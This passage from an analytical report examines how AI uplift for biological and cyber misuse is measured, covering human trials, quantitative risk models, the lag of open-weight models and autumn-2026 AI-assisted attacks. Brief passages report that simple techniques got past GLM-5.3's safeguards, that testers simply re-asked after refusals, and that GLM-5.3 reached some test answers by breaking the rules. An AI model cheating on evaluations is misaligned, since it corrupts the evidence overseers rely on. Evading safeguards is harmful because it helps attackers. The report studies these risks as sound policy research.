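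The partial results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

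Hong and colleagues concluded that AI had not substantially increased completion of complex laboratory work. That is a fair summary of the result, but the range of estimates includes a doubling of completion. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, so it did not test whether AI could help someone obtain them.

### Why the results differ

A computer-based trial that used many of the same models found a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The gap between the two trials is therefore more likely due to the type of task than to the generation of model.

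*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. A chatbot can answer a written question on its own, but a person still has to learn to handle cells without contaminating them. In Active Site's laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to describe.

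The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. In Active Site's trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and participants with AI chose the right ones no more often than those without it.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Measured uplift can therefore rise as people learn to use the models better, even if the models themselves don't change.

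The larger effect is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had 57 participants, but only ten of them answered the questions in six of the eight sets of tasks. Those ten alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability, but the result still depends on a few people.

A finding of "no difference" with an older model is weak evidence about current ones. The 2024 trials predate o3, and Active Site's participants used models from the summer of 2025. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported that all 13 open-weight models in its comparison beat the expert reference score on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens. These scores are a good reason not to rely on the old trials, although they do not establish how much the models would help a novice.

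A finding of uplift stays valid longer than a finding of no uplift. If a 2025 model helped novices with a task, a more capable model with similar safeguards will probably help them too. The size of the measured uplift may be out of date, but it is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Why trials are hard to keep current

Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. Active Site's laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results appeared almost six months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the eight-week trial, so the AI group's tools changed partway through. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model in another study began refusing more requests after an update, and that the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. Testing a newer model is also expensive, because it usually means recruiting new participants.

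Keeping AI away from the control group is also hard. Unlike people in a drug trial's control group, who usually cannot get the drug, participants in an AI trial can often open a chatbot on their phones, at work or at home. Ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers too. Active Site issued laptops and phones with AI tools blocked, but four people in its internet group still reported using AI occasionally.

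If members of the control group secretly use AI, the measured uplift is too small. In the invented trial, the success rate was 10% with internet search and 30% with the new model. If a fifth of the control group secretly used the new model, that group's success rate would rise to 14%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to 16. A developer could present a badly supervised trial as evidence that its model adds little.

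Researchers can limit the effect of cheating in a no-AI group by restricting devices, or by letting participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used AI and then excluding their results. A strict no-AI group no longer represents how most people work, but it remains useful as a fixed baseline. The most useful trial would include both an internet-only group and a group with open-weight models, though it would cost the most.

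### From uplift to risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would not necessarily make an attack five times as likely, and risk models are meant to make the steps between the two figures explicit.

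*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a particular setting. This one concerns a closed AI assistant, and its model is based on how much time attackers spend. In the model, an attempt takes weeks or months of work, and attackers differ in how long they will persist. AI speeds up the work, but attackers also have to spend time getting around the safeguards.

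The model calculates risk as:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

A developer first estimates the existing risk if it does not release the assistant. It then estimates *p(t)* for an assistant with no safeguards, using expert judgement and tests of dangerous capabilities. Next, it pays a red team to try to break the safeguards and measure how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The developer adds this time to the attackers' work and recalculates the risk. The assistant's uplift is the risk with safeguards minus the existing risk.

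In a hypothetical case, 100 groups make an attempt each year. With an assistant that has no safeguards, each month of work adds two percentage points to a group's chance of success. Safeguards delay every group by two months.

| Time a group will spend | Number of groups | Chance without the assistant | Chance with the unprotected assistant | Chance with the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
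| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10 | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.7** | **4.2** | **1.4** |

The protected assistant adds 0.7 successes a year, and the unprotected one would add 3.5. Multiplying either figure by the damage per success would give the harm added each year. The safeguards help mostly by making less persistent groups run out of time.

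Clymer and colleagues also use simulations to see how quickly a developer must react if the safeguards suddenly fail. In their example, the risk exceeded the limit three months after someone discovered a method that defeated all the safeguards, because attackers still needed time to do the work. A developer that could respond within one month would have acted in time. A one-month response would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

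The model assumes a fixed number of attempts each year and treats time as the only way AI affects risk. A real assistant might also encourage more people to try. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values cautious enough to avoid understating the risk. They also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

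The method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research organisation SaferAI, accounts for AI's effect on the number of attackers, how often they try and the damage they do, as well as on their chance of success. It can therefore include people who would not have tried without AI.

The modellers base their figures for attacks without AI on past attacks, threat reports and expert review. To estimate AI's effect, experts consider attackers who have a model with a given score on a cybersecurity test. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their disagreements and estimate again.

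Unlike a single best guess, a simulation shows how widely the total could vary. It picks a value from each factor's range, multiplies the values together and repeats the process many times. If there were between 50 and 200 attempts a year, for instance, each with a 1% to 4% chance of success, the expected number of successes could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8 a year.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven. However, human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine, and AI models playing the role of experts estimated it for the rest. The AI estimates were often lower than the human ones where the researchers could compare them. The human experts disagreed more about the numbers of attackers and attempts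 than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

The seven increases are for AI in general, compared with almost no AI, so they do not show what any one new model would add. To estimate that, an assessor could run the calculation twice, once with the test scores of the best available model and once with the new model's scores, and compare the results. Some errors would matter less in this comparison. For example, if the experts had overestimated the damage per attack by 50%, both totals would be 50% too high, but their ratio would be unchanged.

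### Adding an available model to the estimate

Suppose the earlier case of 100 groups also includes an open-weight model that is as helpful as the unprotected assistant but takes a month to set up. With this model, a group that will spend six months on an attempt has five months to use it and a 10% chance of success. A group that will spend three months has a 4% chance, and one that will spend only a month has no chance. Each group chooses the best route to the harm that it knows about and can use.

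| Groups able to use the open-weight model | Expected successes without the new assistant | With the protected assistant | With the unprotected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Half of each type | 1.45 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| All | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

If every group can use the open-weight model, the protected assistant adds no risk, because the open-weight model is the better route. This holds only while the assistant's safeguards are in place. Removing them would raise the expected number of successes from 2.2 to 4.2, so the assistant's low marginal risk is not a reason to remove them.

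Of the two extra successes, 1.2 would come from the groups that will spend only a month, because setting up the open-weight model would take them the whole month. The other 0.8 would come from more persistent groups, which would save the month of set-up.

The result changes if somebody publishes a version of the open-weight model that needs no set-up. If all 100 groups know about it, the expected total is 4.2 successes a year with or without safeguards on the new assistant, so crediting the open-weight model is justified. If only half the groups of each type know about it, the expected total is 2.8 with safeguards and 4.2 without, so the safeguards still prevent 1.4 successes a year.

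Which groups know also matters. Suppose that the 40 more persistent groups all know about the easy version and the other 60 do not. The total is then 3.0 successes with safeguards and 4.2 without. The safeguards don't stop the persistent groups but still prevent 1.2 successes among the rest. A developer that considered only the most capable attackers would miss this benefit.

The example leaves out any gain from using both models together, which is the third of Williams and colleagues' conditions. Such a gain could mean that even the protected assistant adds risk when every group already has the open-weight model.

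Human trials can help estimate the chances of success in these tables, and red teams can estimate how long the safeguards delay an attacker. But the trials described here gave participants a ready-to-use model, so they could not measure how many attackers would find and run an open-weight model on their own. Using an open-weight control group in effect means assuming that every attacker could do this. If many cannot, the trial will underestimate how much a new, easier-to-use model adds.

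## How fast capabilities spread and what followed

How much a new model helps attackers depends partly on how soon they can download something as good. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This delay is the availability lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one.

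### How AISI and Epoch AI measured the lag

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counts the months between their release dates. The researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually need more than ten years' experience. They also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack called The Last Ones.

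| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The 4 and the 7 in AISI's estimate are GLM-5.2's results on the two kinds of test, so the range is not a margin of error. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind than that on the network attack. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer of those tests and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

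Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cybersecurity, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimate is based on an index that combines scores on cybersecurity tests. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Some scores on the index are based on only a few tests.

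Much of the difference between the two estimates may come from how each group counted the lag. March and April were six to seven months before Epoch AI published its figure in October 2026, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. Counting from release to release, as AISI does, would reduce the lag in Epoch AI's scores to four to five months. A lag counted up to the present grows by a month every month until somebody releases a better open model. Counting to the present is useful for judging what attackers can download today, while AISI's method is better for estimating how long a new capability takes to spread.

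The lag also depends on which abilities the tests cover. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months on general ability since January 2026, so they appeared further behind on cyber than overall. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber. Both results could be right, since they come from different tests of different models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so it is a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks.

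Cheating can make the lag look shorter than it is, because a tester who misses it would credit the model with skill it had not shown. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model reached some correct answers by breaking the rules.

### Biology

Comparable figures for biology are hard to find. In its July analysis, AISI covered only cyber and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. This gap in the evidence is serious because the best models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

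OpenAI's study of gpt-oss gives a rough estimate of how far open models lagged behind closed ones in 2025. OpenAI released the closed model o3 in April and the open-weight gpt-oss in August. After retraining, gpt-oss matched o3 on only some biology tests, so the lag was about four months on those and longer on the rest. OpenAI built both models, so a rival without its methods might have needed more time.

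Scores also don't measure how readily a model will help. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison. An open model that knows less than a closed one can therefore still give a would-be attacker more help.

### What shortens the lag

Published research helps followers catch up because a developer that knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments its inventor ran. Published weights can save them even more work. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text (noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). The two releases were only about two months apart. GLM-5.2 was already free to download, so another company with enough chips and suitable data could have started from the same place.

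Z.ai's announcement is evidence that a developer can gain a lot of hacking ability without training a new base model. But the company described the work as "scaling" post-training, so it may still have been expensive.

The cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, work that cost $1,000 would cost about $77 a year later. This figure is for using models, but the decline lowers training costs too, because much post-training consists of having a model attempt tasks many times.

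### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can shorten the lag because the trained model gets some of the benefit of the stronger developer's research and training. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If both allegations are true, it is hard to tell how much of Kimi K3's progress came from distillation and how much from the chips.

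The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's uneven results support the accusation. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but was far behind American models at building exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain few good answers to them. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that even closed models had only recently become able to build complete exploits, and a model that trails the leading ones is likely to be weakest at their newest capabilities.

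GLM-5.3 also complicates the argument. It came out within weeks of Kimi K3 and had strong exploit-building skills, although the same filters should have kept Z.ai from copying those skills from Claude. Z.ai may have developed them itself or obtained them from another source.

Neither the accusation nor the test results show how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. The best evidence would be the developers' training records, or an experiment that trained the same model with and without the copied outputs.

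If distillation does contribute much, filters on closed models have a benefit that most uplift estimates leave out. Besides keeping dangerous answers from attackers, they keep those answers out of competitors' training data. A company that dropped a filter because an open model was already as capable could help make the next open model more capable.

### What users need besides the weights

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At two bytes each, they take up 640 gigabytes, about 20 times the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card. Compression can greatly reduce this, but most individuals would still have to rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model for them.

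Renting access to a hosted model is cheap. AISI estimated that one full-length run of its simulated network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched them against. The need for hardware therefore keeps out few people who are willing to use a hosting company. A host can add filters and watch for misuse, but a customer it blocks can move to another host.

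The developer's own safeguards may not hold either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models; when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again.

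Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks of testing and acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after that.

Attackers need less skill than they used to. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model, working by itself, identified the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each, although security researchers had designed the experiment. A real attacker would also have to get people to visit a malicious website and then make use of whatever the attack exposed.

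### The attacks of autumn 2026

Until September, the clearest change was that people were finding more software flaws. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April (Emberson 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). Anthropic had given the model to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. These numbers mostly reflect defenders' work and are not evidence that attackers were using the flaws.

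Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. A poll of individuals can miss attacks on companies, and the September poll was too early to show what happened in October.

On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the country could soon face an unprecedented rise in incidents. Experts had not yet seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the surge in discovered ones (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The experts' observation is compatible with the NCSC's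 later announcement, because attackers can switch to AI tools before the total number of attacks changes much, and victims often take weeks to discover and report a breach.

The NCSC blamed software that lets an AI model carry out an attack largely by itself. Security testers had built these tools to check their own organisations' defences. The most prominent was Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

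A public database, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It lists 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026, up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). But the database counts published reports, and journalists and security companies have probably become more interested in AI attacks. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases.

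### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. The weights of GLM-5.3, a model with similar capabilities, had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence of harm. He expected more incidents but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

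A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software, and thought "fine" had been too vague and had undersold this. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse.

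Some commentators had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained Mythos. By late October there was a great deal of emergency repair work, but Lambert did not think public infrastructure was failing. That counts against the strongest predictions, at least over two months. Publishing such a model could still add substantial risk, because a rise in successful attacks can do serious harm without bringing down a country's infrastructure.

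Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models refused to help, according to Axios. A full estimate of the harm an open model adds has to subtract this benefit.

### Whether open models caused the rise

The timing fits, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August and the NCSC dates the rise from September. But in the same months, attack software also spread, the surge in disclosures gave attackers many newly published flaws to study, and closed models improved too.

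The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks to this software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to companies' hosted models. It did not estimate how many attackers used each. If most were buying access to closed models, the rise would be evidence of weak control over accounts, and withholding open weights would have prevented little of it. The database cannot show whether they were, because its reports name a model in only 119 of the 289 cases.

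Even when investigators recover an open model from an attacker's computer, they learn only what the attacker used. To estimate the model's marginal uplift, they also need to know what the attacker would have done without it. Some attackers would have used a resold closed model or an older open one, and others would not have tried. Comparing similar attackers with and without access would provide much stronger evidence, but nobody can run that experiment on criminals.

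The NCSC's account is more informative about how AI adds risk. The NCSC found that attackers used no new weaknesses and that the AI agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. But it still described "an uplift in capability", because the agents work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 1% succeed. If AI lets them make 5,000 attempts with the same success rate, successful attacks rise from 10 to 50 a month, an increase that would be missed by testing only whether the model could do something new.

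The NCSC also wrote that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Many of these attacks succeed because an organisation has left an old password key or an unprotected connection exposed. Such weaknesses existed before AI, and organisations left them in place because attackers often failed to find them. An AI agent can now find one in minutes. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The fact that these attacks are preventable is a good reason to fix the weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the added risk is small.

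### How long an availability finding lasts

A finding that no open-weight model has a capability can be out of date within months. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 on cyber tests about a month after GLM-5.2 came out, and GLM-5.3 followed in August 2026. AISI had cautioned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large advances Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, GLM-5.3 was within two points of GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index and within five of Mythos Preview. An assessment that took 16 months, the average for the old export cases, would outlast two seven-month lags.

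Closed models have since become more capable. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC drew attention on 1 December to two AI models that had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no planted flaw. If open models again took four to seven months to catch up, people could download a model with similar ability between about April and July 2027. The lag could easily be longer or shorter this time, but a developer that relies on no such model being available should expect to check again well before the summer.

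AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models, but four months is short for an organisation that takes weeks to install an update.

A finding that an open-weight model has a capability rarely stops being true, since nobody can recall the copies. But it can be wrong from the start, for example if the model cheated on the test, and it covers only the level that was tested. GLM-5.3's score of 160 may support a claim that attackers can already get the help a closed model offered in March, but it isn't evidence that help is available at the level of October's best closed models, which scored 171. If the comparator is a closed model, even a correct finding can stop being true overnight, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model.

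Defences can make a permanently available capability less useful. The Firefox attacks relied on the delay between Mozilla publishing a fix and users receiving it. If Mozilla shortened that delay, GLM-5.3 would be just as capable, but attackers using it would have less time to exploit each flaw. Stealthier attack tools could have the opposite effect, making the same open model more harmful. The NCSC reports that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier.

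## How availability evidence is distorted

Much of the evidence about availability comes from people with an interest in the answer. Exporters gain when officials accept a foreign product as comparable, and AI developers may be able to relax safeguards when a rival's model matches their own. In AI, the best-documented distortion is unfair comparison between models. There is less evidence that developers choose baselines to suit their results, or make a capability available and later cite its availability, although they have reasons to do both.

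### Choosing or changing the baseline

A developer that picks its baseline after testing can pick the one that makes its model look least dangerous. No clear example of this has emerged from the system cards (the technical reports developers publish with their models) of 2025 and 2026. Outsiders would struggle to spot one, because a system card includes only the comparisons the developer chose to report.

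OpenAI added two comparison models partway through its gpt-oss study, which made gpt-oss look like less of an advance. But attackers could download both models, so leaving them out would have been misleading too.

Even an honest search for the strongest comparator tends to overstate how capable that comparator is. Suppose four available models would each solve 50% of all possible questions, and a test measures each with an independent standard error of five percentage points. The highest of the four scores will average about 55% through luck alone, so a new model that really solves 55% will seem to add nothing. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the comparator on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

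Test set-ups also change between system cards. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI used one set-up for its capture-the-flag exercises up to o3 and another from GPT-5 onwards. The difference between the published scores of o3 and GPT-5 therefore reflects the new set-up as well as the new model. There is no sign that OpenAI made the change to flatter a result.

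Changes to the policies themselves are better documented. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in 2025 Anthropic compared its models, before safeguards were applied, with a fixed 2023 baseline. From February to May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons specified no baseline. Nothing suggests that this omission affected a decision, but readers of the policy could not have known which baseline applied.

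Rules about competitors have loosened more clearly. Williams and colleagues trace the changes:

- Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting the government. From October 2024 it could consider doing so if a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.
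- OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no such provision. The company added one in April 2025.
- Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had none either. It added one in February 2025 and reworded it that September.

An earlier Google wording, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, allowed weaker security if similar models were widely available and had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". To allow this, the September version requires only that similar public models have weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores company policies, marked Google DeepMind down because the new version formally lets the company justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

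The companies made these changes publicly, and none is known to have rewritten a rule so that it could release a particular model. But all three moved towards giving competitors more weight, and each could do so without anyone else's consent.

### Unfair comparisons

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Fort soon argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already widely accessible. Fort's company, AISLE, gave eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

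Before testing the open models, AISLE cut out the faulty function and explained what it did. Mythos Preview had found the flaw without that help. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

Another weakness of the test, which an outside critic pointed out within days, was that a program that called everything flawed would have passed. AISLE then gave six models both the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. In a code base with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, that error rate would produce about 6,660 false alarms. The rate might be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw.

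Fort's qualifications spread less widely than the conclusion. The Decoder ran the headline *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, although its article noted that the tests did not cast doubt on the model's overall performance. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, sceptics widely cited AISLE's work, and well-known commentators such as the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted it.

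AISLE builds systems that use other companies' models to find flaws, so it benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model. But it published its full transcripts and the unfavourable follow-up, which let others correct the claim.

Epoch AI found two more mistakes in the same debate, both of which people could make in good faith. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an early internal version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference. On Epoch AI's combined index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

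A developer has a stronger motive than the outside commentators in these cases to overrate a comparator if its own duties depend on the comparison. Tse and colleagues, for example, recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and standard evaluations for those that only match them. This puts effort where the added risk is likely to be greatest, but a developer could reduce its obligations by exaggerating what closed models can do.

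A developer could plausibly underrate a rival's safeguards, but this error has not been documented so far. Secrecy makes those safeguards hard to judge, and Williams and colleagues note that two companies may get equal protection from different techniques. Developers also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, so a confident ranking of someone else's deserves suspicion.

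### Creating the availability oneself

If a developer can cite a model it has published as the baseline for its next one, each release makes the next easier to justify. Raman, Madkour and colleagues call this "a slippery slope" in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and argue that developers should not judge an open-weight release against their own previous one.

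Company policies leave room for a developer to count its own earlier releases as evidence that a capability is already available. The passage on marginal uplift in Microsoft's 2025 framework, for example, does not exclude Microsoft's own open-weight models from the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether a baseline should include a company's own systems or only its competitors'. No developer is known to have used an earlier release in this way to justify releasing a dangerous model. The closest documented case comes from export control in the 1990s, when the Commerce Department counted American computers already in circulation as a reason to permit more sales.

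Splitting an advance into small steps can also hide it from tests. Suppose a developer's models improve from 40% to 60% on a 100-question test over five releases, gaining four points each time. The standard error of each comparison is about seven points, so the developer can truthfully report after each release that it found no significant difference. But the first and last models differ by 20 points, almost three standard errors. Developers release frequent updates for commercial reasons, so this can happen without any plan to evade a limit.

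### One-sided scrutiny

AI developers usually run the tests used to decide how much protection their models need, and outside reviewers are not always independent of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Such arrangements also favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how people use a system.

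Comparing a model's scores with those of one that is already available is quick, but finding out whether attackers know about the available model and can run it is slow. If developers pay only for score comparisons, the evidence will show little about who can use the available model.

A reviewer can also distort the record by contesting only one kind of finding, as the Defense Department did when it objected to findings that a technology was available but never to findings that it was not. A developer might do the reverse by rechecking only the results that would delay a release. Suppose a test detects a dangerous gain 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If the developer repeats every alarming test and acts only if the repeat is also alarming, the false alarm rate falls to 1%, but the share of real gains it misses rises from 10% to 19%.

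No published record shows a developer doing this systematically, though the drafter of Anthropic's 2026 policy described the kind of pressure that could lead to it. Repeating the tests behind a sample of reassuring results as well would show how many real gains the first tests missed.

### Ignoring real availability

The opposite error is to treat a capability as scarce when people can already get it. The US government sometimes did this openly, as with President Clinton's encryption exemption, although it could have had other reasons for keeping a control.

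An AI developer may exaggerate how new its model's abilities are, because a unique model attracts customers and influence. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws, but not in finding them. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so extra searching might explain much of the increase.

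The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than earlier tools. One project is a small sample, and curl may have had few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms.

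This shows that an announcement covering two skills can make both seem equally new, not that Anthropic knowingly ignored other models' abilities. Fort warned that treating AI security as something only a restricted model can do might discourage organisations from using the tools they already have. AISLE would benefit if organisations bought such tools, but defenders do lose time when they wait for access to a restricted model.

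### Remedies

No single remedy addresses all these distortions. Some remedies already exist in part. Others are inferred from the export-control record, and no AI developer has adopted them.

| Remedy | Distortion it addresses | Where it comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report against a fixed and a moving baseline | Switching baselines; small steps | Anthropic partly does this by reporting absolute risk and, where relevant, marginal risk | More tests, including of old models |
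| Name the comparator in advance | Choosing it after the result | Inferred from export control, where an exporter had to identify the foreign item | The comparator may be out of date by release |
| Test the comparator independently | Overrated rivals; one-sided evidence | AISI and CAISI already test leading open-weight models | Scarce expertise and limited access to closed models |
| Exclude the developer's own releases | Self-created availability | Raman and colleagues, for open-weight models | The result overstates what blocking the next model would achieve |
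| Keep a running total of accepted increases | Splitting an advance | Inferred from Part 768's rule against incremental licensing | Companies must share sensitive estimates |
| Give each finding an expiry date | Reliance on old evidence | Anthropic's regular reports come close; a fixed date is inferred from Part 768's lack of one | Repeated testing |

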